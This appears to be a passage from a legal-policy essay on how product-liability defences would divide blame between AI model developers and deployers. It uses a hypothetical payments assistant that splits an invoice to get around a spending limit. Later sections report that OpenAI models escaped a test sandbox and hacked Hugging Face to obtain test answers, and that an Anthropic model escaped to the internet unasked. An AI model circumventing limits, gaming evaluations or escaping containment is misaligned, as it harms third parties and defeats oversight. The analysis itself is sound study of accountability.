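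Courts have mostly limited the learned-intermediary rule to medical products, but they can extend it. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Illinois Appellate Court Extends Learned Intermediary Doctrine, Overturns $60 Million NEC Verdict* describes a decision applying the rule to infant formula given under a doctor's direction in a neonatal intensive care unit.

Another rule applies when the injured person should already have known about the danger. The California Supreme Court's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008) concerned William Johnson, an air-conditioning technician who said toxic gas had scarred his lungs. The gas can form when a technician heats a pipe that still contains refrigerant. Johnson sued a manufacturer of some of the equipment he repaired, because it had not warned him.

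The technician had completed a year-long course and held the highest federal certificate for this work. Since 1997 he had received a safety sheet with every purchase of the refrigerant. He said he had read the sheet but had not understood that he should avoid heating the refrigerant. The court held that this made no difference, because people with his training should have known. A manufacturer can't find out which technicians have forgotten or misread their manuals.

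This sophisticated-user rule could not have helped Special Electric, because Webb had no comparable training and nobody had told him that the dust could cause cancer. The company's defense therefore had to depend on what Johns-Manville knew.

### Where the doctrine stops

States disagree about whether a supplier can rely on an employer to warn its workers. In *Rickicki*, another silica case, the suppliers offered evidence that the employer knew about the hazard and had received proper warnings. The New York court still refused to apply the doctrine, as *Informed Intermediary Doctrine Not Applicable to Industrial Employer and Its Employees* (Barclay Damon, 2018) reports. *Shades of Gray* (Nelson, 2004) takes almost the opposite view and recommends limiting the defence to employment. Webb worked for a company further down the supply chain, and the California Supreme Court left open how its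 test would apply to the buyer's own employees. *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (Morrison Foerster, 2016) suggests that many kinds of component supplier might be able to use the defence, not only those that sell raw materials.

The doctrine is a defense only to the claim that a supplier failed to warn. The jury in *Webb* separately considered whether the asbestos was defectively designed and decided it was not. If the ski bindings had been designed so badly that they jammed with every kind of boot, telling the rental shop would not have fixed the design.

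The supplier must also be able to describe the danger. In California, a supplier has no duty to warn about a danger that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available, so it needs no defence. But if it should have discovered the danger and missed it, as the developer of an AI model easily might, it could not have warned the buyer and would struggle to prove that it had relied on the buyer to warn others.

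## Would either defence protect the developer of a general-purpose model?

The component-supplier defence could protect a model developer, but only if the model was not itself defective and the developer had little to do with designing the product that caused the harm. The sophisticated-intermediary doctrine would probably help less often, because developers tend to know more than their customers about how a model fails. Judges developed both defences for physical goods such as valves and sand, so a court would first have to decide how similar a model is to those goods.

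### The model as a multi-purpose part

A developer's best argument is that its model has many different uses. Ramakrishnan counts foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots and agents, among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised. Other products might use the payments assistant's weights to write software, answer a hotel's guests and summarise medical records. To make all these products safe, the developer would have to learn bookkeeping, hotel management and medicine, and then check its customers' designs. Section 5 is meant to spare suppliers this duplicated work.

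The danger also comes from combining the model with a payment tool. A model that can only return text can't move money, and the bookkeeping company connected this one to the tool. The developer didn't write the tool and may never have seen it, so it could not have added a running total for each invoice to the tool. The developer could certainly have foreseen that somebody would let the model make payments, but in *O'Neil*, foreseeing a dangerous combination was not enough to make the pump and valve makers liable.

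Deployers sometimes change the part as well. Zhang argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning by another company as ordinary use of a model. Zhang says fine-tuning reshapes the model's behaviour, risks and suitable uses, so the current rules separate legal responsibility from actual control. If the bookkeeping company trained its copy on old invoices and the copy then became less reliable at keeping to limits, the company would have changed the part before installing it.

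The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman also makes an economic argument in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He warns that if model-makers were strictly liable for other companies' products, they might offer only their own. Outside developers could then no longer build on the models, and an industry with few large companies would become more concentrated. The Teflon problem would recur, with far more customers losing their supplier.

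### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a valve, which opens when the machine opens it, the model in the payments assistant did something that nobody at the bookkeeping company chose. It received a $2,000 invoice and a rule against splitting payments, and it produced two requests for $1,000. In this respect the model is more like the power tools in *Tellez-Cordova*, whose own motion released the harmful dust, than the pumps in *O'Neil*. The developer could reply that the motor in a meat grinder also moves by itself, and that a court excused its maker. But that motor ran as everybody expected, whereas the model did something its operator had forbidden.

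The developer of a hosted model also keeps the model and can retrain or replace it after the sale, whereas Crane and Warren had delivered their equipment at least 20 years before O'Neil came aboard. A valve maker that could replace the valve in every customer's machine overnight would struggle to argue that its responsibility ended on delivery. This argument against the developer mostly disappears when customers download the weights.

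The defence is also harder to use when the developer hosts the model. Ramakrishnan describes a developer whose staff fail to notice that a customer is misusing a hosted model. The model may have no defect, and the developer's fault lies in how it supervised access, so showing that the model was a sound component would not answer the claim.

Finally, the case for excusing suppliers assumes that they would need to know each customer's industry to make the part safe. Obeying a plain numerical limit requires no knowledge of bookkeeping. If a model breaks such limits in a payments assistant, a purchasing agent and a travel-booking service, the developer can look for one cause and correct it once. The model is then closer to the air valve in *Beauchamp*, whose maker might have protected all its customers with a single set of warnings.

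The comparison with a multi-purpose part therefore suits some failures much better than others. Detecting that nobody ordered the goods requires the client's records, which only the bookkeeping company can supply. But nearly every customer needs a model to follow the operator's instructions, so a developer that called this each deployer's responsibility would be denying responsibility for a basic function of its own product.

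### Five factors from component law

Courts could borrow from the law of components without treating it as a defence that either succeeds or fails. Beatriz Botero Arcila, a professor at Sciences Po Law School, takes this approach in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025). She divides the life of an AI system into at least three stages: programming, fine-tuning and implementation. Different companies may handle each stage, and others may sell them ingredients such as labelled data. From the cases on raw materials and components, she draws several factors for deciding who should be liable:

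- the relative expertise of the companies involved;
- the stage at which it would be most efficient to adopt a safety measure;
- the context in which the system operates;
- whether the supplier of a component should foresee specific uses and risks;
- how far each company participated in the outcome that caused the harm.

The first two closely resemble the factors from *Verge*, the garbage truck case. The five do not all favour the same company in the split payment case. The developer knows more about models and the bookkeeping company more about payments. A running total is easiest to add when somebody builds the payment tool, but only training can make the model more reliable. The context counts against the bookkeeping company, which gave the model access to other people's money. A developer that advertises its model for use with tools should foresee payments, though perhaps not this particular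 arrangement. On participation, the bookkeeping company chose the tool and the permissions, and the developer's model determined the transfers.

An unweighted list of factors gives judges a lot of freedom and companies little certainty about who will pay. But it works better than a yes-or-no defence when several companies are each at fault, which Botero Arcila expects to be common. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes her as saying that AI accidents often result from several mistakes, which are hard to trace because the systems are complex.

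That passage comes from a separate report she wrote for Mozilla. She proposes that companies along the chain share responsibility if the injured person can show fault. She also thinks the law should make fault easier to prove, by giving claimants better access to evidence and by easing or shifting the burden of proof. She would keep stricter liability for some cases.

### The payments assistant in four versions

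Small changes in the facts can determine whether either defence works. Suppose a court allows the client to sue for a purely financial loss and is willing to apply both defences to a model. In each version below, the assistant pays the false $2,000 invoice in two transfers of $1,000.

| Version | Deciding element | Component-supplier defence | Sophisticated-intermediary doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
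| The deployer left out a hard limit | Whether the model was sound without one | Succeeds if it was | Succeeds only if the deployer knew, or should have known, of this danger and the developer reasonably relied on it |
| The developer's engineers helped design the assistant | Whether their work made it defective | Fails if it did | Weak if they saw that there was no limit |
| The developer knew the model split payments and told no one | The missing warning | Probably fails | Probably fails |
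| The developer runs the assistant itself | No other company stands between developer and client | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The bookkeeping company lacked the hard limit it needed, a running total. The developer would compare itself to the metalworking company, which supplied a sound tank to a customer that never installed the safety devices on it. But if the model was defective and the defect helped cause the loss, the bookkeeping company's carelessness would not excuse the developer, and the client could sue both.

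The client might also claim that the developer should have warned that a prompt is an unreliable spending limit. A line in the terms of service saying that the model can make mistakes would probably be too general to support the intermediary doctrine. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was. The doctrine also fits awkwardly here because it is mainly about passing warnings on, and a warning would have done the client little good unless the client could review payments before they went out. If the developer considered the matter, it was relying on the bookkeeping company to build a check.

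If the developer's visiting engineers only explained how to connect to the model and helped fix errors, a court would probably call this technical advice, which does not make a supplier responsible. The result could change if they worked out what the assistant needed and decided to put the spending rule in the prompt instead of the payment tool. They would then have done at least as much as Colmar, the distributor that chose the parts for a particular conveyor. Fine-tuning a model specifically for this assistant could also count as designing a part for the product.

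The client would still have to connect the engineers' work to the loss. If the engineers had only improved how the assistant reads scanned invoices, and it read this one correctly, their help would be irrelevant. A developer lowers its legal risk by keeping its engineers away from customers' designs, which is an uncomfortable incentive because they may be the people most likely to notice that nothing adds up the payments.

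If the developer's own tests had shown that the model split payments and it had not disclosed this, it would probably lose both defences. A dangerous product without an adequate warning is defective under *Webb*, so the developer could no longer claim to have supplied a sound part. It also could not have relied on the bookkeeping company to pass on information that the company never received. It would be hard for the developer to argue that the company should have known about an unpublished test result.

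The client would also need to show that a warning would have made a difference. Ramakrishnan notes that judges often make this easier through the "heeding presumption", which lets a jury find, on fairly weak evidence, that people would have followed a proper warning. Ramakrishnan also thinks that releasing a model despite knowing of a highly significant risk might justify punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation.

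**The developer as operator.** When the developer runs the assistant itself, as OpenAI ran the agent that bought the eggs, it has built the finished product and deals directly with the client. It cannot blame another manufacturer for the design or rely on an intermediary to warn the client. The developer can still win if it took reasonable care and the product was not defective, but it has to defend the model, prompt, tool and checks together. The client's loss is the same as when the bookkeeping company ran the assistant, and the weights may be too, but the developer loses both defences only because it has taken over the deployer's job.

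### The component claim against Google

A federal trial court in Florida has considered whether a company that supplied a model could be liable as the maker of a component. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where the court treated a chatbot as a product, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company that ran the Character.AI app after her teenage son, Sewell, died by suicide. According to the lawsuit, he had become addicted to a chatbot on the app that played a fictional character.

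In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the component claim against Google. As Goldman recounts, it relied on allegations that:

- Google had invented and first built the model underlying the app;
- Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design;
- Google had given Character Technologies access to its cloud computing infrastructure;
- Google had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app;
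- this integration had made the app defective and caused Sewell's death.

The last two matter most, because together they match the second route to liability in section 5. A developer that only sold access to a standard model would not fit that description. Goldman fears that the court's reasoning could make any model-maker strictly liable for harm from a product that another company builds on its model, but the allegations don't require such a broad reading of the ruling. Still, the allegation of participation nearly repeats the legal test. If that is enough to keep a claim from being dismissed, developers that help their customers could face long and expensive lawsuits that they would eventually win. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* is more favourable to the decision and concludes that existing law seems flexible enough to handle harm from AI without new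 doctrines.

The ruling came at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Google had not yet had a chance to present evidence. This also affected Garcia's claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. She alleged that Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the model, after employees worried that users would read too much meaning into its text. The court thought this could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. Goldman points out that the court could not consider what either company had done since 2021 to address the concern.

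On the same claim, the court also noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. Proof of that could have hurt Google on the component claim too, because a customised service is harder to describe as a multi-purpose part.

The plaintiff did not have to prove these allegations. By early January 2026, Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, according to a news report that Ramakrishnan cites. The ruling shows what allegations can be enough for a component claim to proceed. It doesn't establish that Google participated in the app's design or that its model was defective, and other courts do not have to follow it.

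### When is a model defective in itself?

Much depends on whether the model was sound, which is hard to decide using the usual categories of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a tyre with a weak spot, whereas a tendency to split payments would be in every copy of the weights. The tendency isn't a typical design defect either, because it emerged in training without anyone planning it.

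Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, under which a plaintiff who showed that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could get the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find the developer negligent but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Ordinarily, someone who sues for negligence has to produce evidence of what the company did wrong. Against an AI developer, this could mean finding an expert who can interpret its testing records, and many suitable experts used to work for the leading developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models.

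The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The rule lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence ordinarily causes. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan's main examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusions.

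Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction more precisely. Under one, a model malfunctions if it does something seriously unlawful and injurious by the standards that apply to people, such as a crime or an intentional tort. The split payment would probably not qualify, because an employee who believed the invoice was genuine and paid it in two halves would have broken a company rule but would hardly have committed fraud.

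Under the other definition, a model malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of a third party. The client has a better chance here, because the bookkeeping company had stated the rule plainly and presumably expected the model to follow it. But a developer could lower that expectation by warning prominently that customers should never use a prompt as a spending limit, and the same behaviour might then not count as a malfunction.

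The doctrine is harder to apply when two companies built the product. Ramakrishnan designed it to support an inference about the developer, and that inference is weaker if somebody else wrote the prompt, scaffold and tools. Suppose the bookkeeping company's scaffold had given each instalment to a separate worker that never received the invoice total. The outcome would look like a malfunction, but the scaffold would have caused it.

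Experiments could help a court decide whether the fault lies in the model or in the bookkeeping company's design. An expert could run the same weights with the same rule in several ordinary setups, and then try comparable models in the company's setup. If this model split payments almost everywhere and the others rarely did, the fault would seem to be in the model. If every model split payments in the company's setup but not elsewhere, the company's design would be the more likely cause. Many cases would fall between these results, because the behaviour of current models depends on both the weights and the setup.

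A possible drawback is that plaintiffs who don't need to prove carelessness have less reason to uncover what went on inside the company. Ramakrishnan accepts that this objection has some force but thinks it unfair to make an injured person bear the extra cost for the public's benefit. Plaintiffs would still have a reason to investigate, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase damages. In several lawsuits over suicides and killings, for instance, plaintiffs have alleged that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of its safety staff.

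### What would a developer have to disclose?

To rely on a deployer, a developer would have to warn it of specific dangers, unless the developer knew that the deployer was already aware of them or should have been. For the payments assistant, a useful disclosure would give the results of tests with a payment tool, including how often the model broke a limit stated only in the prompt. It would also explain what made failures more common and recommend that customers enforce a limit on the total in code. Since the developer can replace a hosted model, it would need to repeat the tests and tell customers when the results change.

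Sending every customer every test result would not work either. The court in *O'Neil* worried that people ignore warnings when there are too many, and a small bookkeeping company is unlikely to read hundreds of pages about biology and hacking to find one paragraph on payments. A bank with its own AI specialists might read them, so it would be more reasonable for the developer to rely on the bank, though the bank would still need the facts.

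Deployers can't find such tendencies by inspecting the weights, so they have to test the model, and testing often misses rare failures. Suppose the model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of splitting each payment that exceeds the limit. If the bookkeeping company tests 100 such payments, it has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing no splits. It would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A developer that hosts the model for thousands of companies could see far more of these failures if it looked for them.

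The foundry in *Goodbar* could measure the dust and x-ray its workers, and its industry had known about the danger for decades. But with a new model, there may be no established knowledge for the deployer to share. A developer could fairly expect the bookkeeping company to know that language models make mistakes, but not to know about a particular tendency that appeared with the latest update.

A developer cannot disclose a failure it has not found, and the doctrine is unlikely to protect it if it should have found that failure. This gives developers some reason to test their models, though the fear of creating records that plaintiffs' lawyers could use discourages them.

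Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could counter this by making a developer that loses a case pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed competent independent investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, since any liability gives developers a reason to avoid learning damaging information. The way a developer releases its model poses a similar problem. With hosted access, logs can help a victim show which model an attacker used. With downloaded weights there may be no such evidence, so the riskier form of release can be harder to sue over.

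### Harm without a customer

Both defences assume that the developer supplied something to somebody. In July 2026, OpenAI's models harmed another company even though OpenAI had not sold or released the system involved. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block this. It had put the models in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, whose only route to the internet was an internal service for fetching software.

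The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI, they inferred that Hugging Face, the site where developers publish models, might be storing the test answers, and broke into its servers using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test.

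The California Attorney General filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on November 16, 2026, and no court has yet tested its allegations. The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks, misled the public about its safeguards, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

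OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

California is suing under a statute against unfair business practices and under public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger or obstruct the public. It is not suing as an injured customer. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. If it wins, the court could impose testing duties on OpenAI, even for models it never sells.

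Other rules could easily miss such a case. OpenAI said one of the models was an internal prototype that it never intended to release, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. A law requiring safety tests before release would not have applied to that prototype. Nor would a duty on deployers, if the law defined a deployer as a company that offers a system to customers. California's law on the most powerful models did not require OpenAI to report the attack. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

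Negligence law has no such gap, because it covers risky conduct whether or not the company has sold anything. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that keeps a model to itself but uses it as a sales agent on public message boards. The model confirms a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. Products liability would not apply, since the developer never distributed the model, but the brother could sue for negligence. Hugging Face could presumably make a similar claim, though if it lost only time and money, the rule against recovering purely financial losses might block it.

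It is also hard to say whether the weights or the system failed in July. The models broke into another company's servers in pursuit of a test score, which suggests a problem with their training. But the sandbox had a hole, the filters were off, and nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. If so, they have been making a mistake similar to the bookkeeping company's, with much more capable models. Since OpenAI controlled every layer, a court would not need to divide the blame between companies.

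Like OpenAI's models, an Anthropic model has escaped during a test. KQED reports that in April 2026 a researcher asked Mythos, then at an early stage, to escape from a sealed-off system and report back. The model did so and then, without being asked, worked out a series of steps that got it onto the open internet. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed such failures, but no law required the others to disclose theirs. When a developer tests a model on its own systems, nobody else can contain it.

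## Which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost?

In the bookkeeping case, unlike the July attack, either of two companies could have prevented the harm. Economists who study accident law would ask which could have done so more cheaply, and they call that company the "cheapest cost avoider". If the law makes that company pay for the harm, it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm prevented, and nobody has to buy a more expensive precaution that does the same job. Botero Arcila's factor about the most efficient stage for a safety measure rests on the same idea.

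Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that courts use this principle instead of arguing over whether software is tangible enough to be a product. In *Brookes v. Lyft Inc.*, a Lyft driver hit a pedestrian, who claimed that the company's app was dangerous because drivers had to look away from the road to answer its messages. A Florida court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was in the "best position to control the risk of harm". Sharkey finds similar reasoning in *DeVries*, where the U.S. Supreme Court thought that a turbine maker would often be better placed than the asbestos supplier to warn about asbestos. By analogy, the developer of an image generator might have to warn people or build in safeguards once it learns that customers are fine-tuning the model on sexual images of children. *DeVries* supports the warning better than the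 safeguards, since the case concerned only a duty to warn.

Only Lyft could redesign its app. The principle is harder to apply when two companies can each reduce the same risk, because each precaution one takes leaves less harm for the other to prevent.

### A thousand payment assistants

Suppose a thousand deployers build payments assistants on one model, and each faces $10,000 of expected harm a year, or $10 million in all. Each deployer can add a payment check for $1,000 a year, which cuts its harm by 80%. The developer can improve the model for $2 million a year, which cuts whatever harm remains by 40%.

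| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Model fix only | $2 million | $6 million | $8 million |
| Every deployer adds the check | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Both | $3 million | $1.2 million | $4.2 million |

The fix costs $2 million. If no deployer adds the check, the fix prevents 40% of the $10 million in harm, saving $4 million. If every deployer adds the check, only $2 million of harm remains, so the fix saves $0.8 million, which is less than it costs.

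To find the point where the answer changes, let *s* be the share of deployers that add the check. In millions of dollars, the remaining harm is 10(1 − *s*) + 2*s*, or 10 − 8*s*. The fix saves 40% of that:

0.4 × (10 − 8*s*) = 4 − 3.2*s*

Changing the model covers its cost of 2 only while 4 − 3.2*s* is at least 2, so *s*, the share of deployers that have the check, can be at most 0.625. Above that share, the developer should not change the model.

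The check costs a deployer $1,000 and saves it $8,000 without the fix or $4,800 with it, so it is worth buying either way. The deployers are therefore the cheapest cost avoiders, and each would add the check if it had to pay for its own accidents. If the developer had to pay for everything, the deployers would have no financial reason to add the check. The developer might then buy the fix, and the total cost would be $8 million instead of $3 million. The developer could lower that total by making the check a condition of use, but this is hard to enforce once customers have downloaded the weights.

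The fix still saves $800 per deployer when every check is in place, so it would be worthwhile if the model had more than 2,500 deployers. It would also be worthwhile for the original thousand if it cost only $500,000. But if only deployers were liable, the developer would have no reason to make the fix unless customers would pay more for a more reliable model, and customers may not be able to tell that it is more reliable. If they can't, the law has to give both the developer and the deployers a reason to act.

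This makes a negligence case hard to judge. A jury sees one accident at a company without the check and hears that a better model would have made it less likely. But whether the developer was careless to skip the fix depends on how many of the other 999 deployers had the check. If 900 of the thousand had it, the fix would have saved only $1.12 million.

The example also assumes that the fix removes 40% of the harm whether or not there is a check. The fix is worth less if the check already catches the failures the fix would prevent, and more if the fix prevents failures the check misses.

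### Catastrophes and companies that cannot pay

Suppose the same model also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster that payment checks would not prevent. This adds $5 million a year to the expected harm. If the fix also cut this risk by 40%, it would save another $2 million a year and be worth buying regardless of how many deployers had the check. But nobody has a record of such disasters to estimate the odds from. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the extra saving would be only $200,000 a year, and the fix would again be a waste once every deployer had the check.

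Bankruptcy also changes the calculation, because a deployer can't lose more than it owns. A deployer's $10,000 of expected harm might be a 1% chance of losing $1 million of its clients' money. If the deployer owns only $50,000, its own expected loss is $500 a year. The check costs $1,000 and would reduce that loss by only $400. On these figures, no deployer with less than $125,000 has a financial reason to buy the check. If more than 375 of the thousand deployers have less than that and go without the check, the developer's fix becomes worthwhile.

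Getting the small deployers to add the check would still be cheaper. Lawmakers could require the check directly, or they could require deployers to carry insurance, and insurers might then insist on the check. Lawmakers could also make the developer liable for losses that its customers can't pay, which would give the developer a reason to choose and supervise those customers more carefully.

Developers can run out of money too. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that might cause $200 billion of harm, and a choice of three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from those figures.

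| Programme | Cost | Chance of the harm | Developer's expected loss if liable | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society. But under strict liability, a developer that cared only about its own money would choose the basic programme, which would cost it $60 million, including the expected loss, compared with $205 million for the comprehensive one.

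Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives a better incentive, since a developer that took reasonable care pays no damages. If the advanced programme counted as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But if a jury required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still do better to buy the basic one and risk a lawsuit. So even on Ramakrishnan's own figures, the threat of a negligence suit is too weak to make the developer take the best precautions.

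Liability can even make a developer more reckless. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for has little left to lose, and its best hope of staying in business may be another risky project that earns enough to cover the damages. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and worries that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster towards more powerful AI.

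### Does liability bring risks to light?

In the discussion so far, the companies have known the odds and the costs. In practice, somebody has to discover them, and Sharkey and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether lawsuits help.

Sharkey believes products liability has an "information-forcing" role, and uses prescription drugs as an example. Clinical trials can't show how a drug will affect everyone who later takes it, and the American drug regulator can't closely watch all 11,000 drugs on the market. Manufacturers know more about their own drugs and must update the label when there is reasonable evidence of a serious hazard. Lawsuits uncover unreported hazards and give manufacturers a reason to report them sooner, and the regulator can then tighten its requirements. Sharkey would eventually like AI to have both regulation before release and lawsuits after harm. Until regulators know enough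 to write good rules, lawsuits could protect the public and produce some of the missing information.

Ramakrishnan agrees that lawsuits can reveal what companies have hidden, and cites evidence that lawsuits have helped lead to car recalls. But the prospect of a lawsuit also discourages a developer from looking for problems, because test records that could show it took care could also show that it knew of the danger. Strict liability would not remove this disincentive, because juries can still award higher damages against a company that knew.

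The drug industry is weaker support for Sharkey's interim plan than it first appears. Drug companies run trials because they can't sell a drug without them, so lawsuits add to evidence the regulator has already demanded. Ramakrishnan points out that AI developers face no comparable regulator, which makes it more tempting for them not to investigate. Their failure to investigate would also matter more, because so much of the expertise on advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. Lawsuits are good at extracting a company's records, but they may also lead it to keep fewer. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI developers.

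Ramakrishnan suggests stronger penalties that legislatures could try. After a catastrophe, for example, directors might be personally liable if their company had never hired independent investigators. A developer might also pay extra damages for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used. But these penalties still depend on somebody winning a lawsuit after the harm, against a company that may no longer be able to pay.

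Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks beforehand, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan had argued for relying on tort law instead because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but now writes that they are appearing. The argument for these requirements is strongest for very large harms. If a customer loses $2,000, the bookkeeping company can probably pay, and a regulator would have little reason to get involved.

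### A weak rule can make products less safe

Lawmakers who regulate in advance have to decide which companies to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how starting with deployers can go wrong, even though they know how people will use the product.

In the simplest version, a developer brings a product to safety level *x* at a cost of *x*². A deployer then raises it to level *y* at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². Because costs grow with the square, each further improvement is more expensive than the last. The finished product earns *y*. If the two companies split this equally and there is no regulation, the developer stops at 0.25, the deployer raises the product to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

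Now a regulator requires the deployer, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety altogether. The deployer then has to raise safety from 0 to 0.49, which costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and complies. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. Without the rule, cutting its safety spending would have lowered the developer's profit, because a deployer starting from 0 would have stopped at 0.25, leaving both companies with less revenue.

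That fall is small, but the same formulas give a worse result for weaker rules. If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the companies divide the revenue, some weak minimum lowers safety, provided each company gets part of it. In their example of companies that negotiate their shares after learning the rule, the developer gets about 88% of the revenue and the deployer makes no profit.

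A minimum of 0.5 or more can't backfire, and minimums for both companies can leave everybody better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A promise between the companies would not have achieved this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the deployer would have earned more by doing less than 1, and the developer would have expected that. The law makes the promise binding, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

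The result depends on some strong assumptions. The analysis assumes that safer products earn more, which requires customers to recognise safety and be willing to pay for it. It leaves out harm to third parties, and it assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly and that everyone complies with the rule. It also treats safety as a single quantity that both companies add to, although training can't give a model information from purchase records it never receives. Laufer and colleagues found both effects again when they let the companies invest in performance as well, but that version keeps most of these assumptions.

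The model is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, but it identifies a real danger in a duty that falls only on deployers and demands less than the market already provides. But it isn't always a problem when a developer does less. In the example of the thousand deployers, the developer was right to skip the fix once most deployers had the check, because the check cost less and total harm still fell.

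### Regulating companies that modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) assumes that lawmakers will regulate the original developers of powerful models, and asks whether they should also regulate the companies that modify those models. It focuses on the European Union and the United Kingdom. Its definition of these companies covers scaffolding as well as fine-tuning, so it includes the bookkeeping company but not anyone who uses a model unmodified.

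Companies that modify a model can undo the developer's safety work or make the model more capable, often cheaply. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. Most of the modifications improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A regulator with power over only the original developer couldn't directly stop a company from making a dangerous modification.

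But there are many of these companies. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules, and there may be too few experts to assess every company. A company that can access a model only through an API may also be unable to tell how its changes have affected the model. Confirmed cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", although Williams and colleagues think this may be partly because the cause is hard to prove.

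Putting the whole duty on the original developer also has drawbacks. The developer can't predict every modification, and most controls are impractical once people can download the weights. To protect itself, it might forbid useful changes or store customers' conversations for long periods. It might also set up a subsidiary to make changes that the law forbids the developer to make.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both the original developers and the companies that modify their models. Regulations on the original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Duties on modifying companies would come later, if enough evidence of harm appeared. They would apply only to a company that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards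 or had another reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. That company would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that it had dealt with it.

The bookkeeping company would almost certainly have no duties under this test, because it removed no safeguard and a lost $2,000 is not the kind of risk the proposal addresses. The test makes sense for modifications that could help someone build a weapon, but it would leave the payment check, the most cost-effective precaution in the example, to tort law and contracts. If the developer's terms of service include an indemnity, the bookkeeping company may have to reimburse the developer for any damages, even if the developer could have prevented the harm at a lower cost.

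### Proving which layer failed

The client who lost $2,000 has an invoice and a bank statement. The bookkeeping company has the prompt, the scaffold and the payment records, and the developer has the training and test records. Each company has a reason to blame the other. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help the client get the case to a jury, but the jury would still need evidence of what went wrong.

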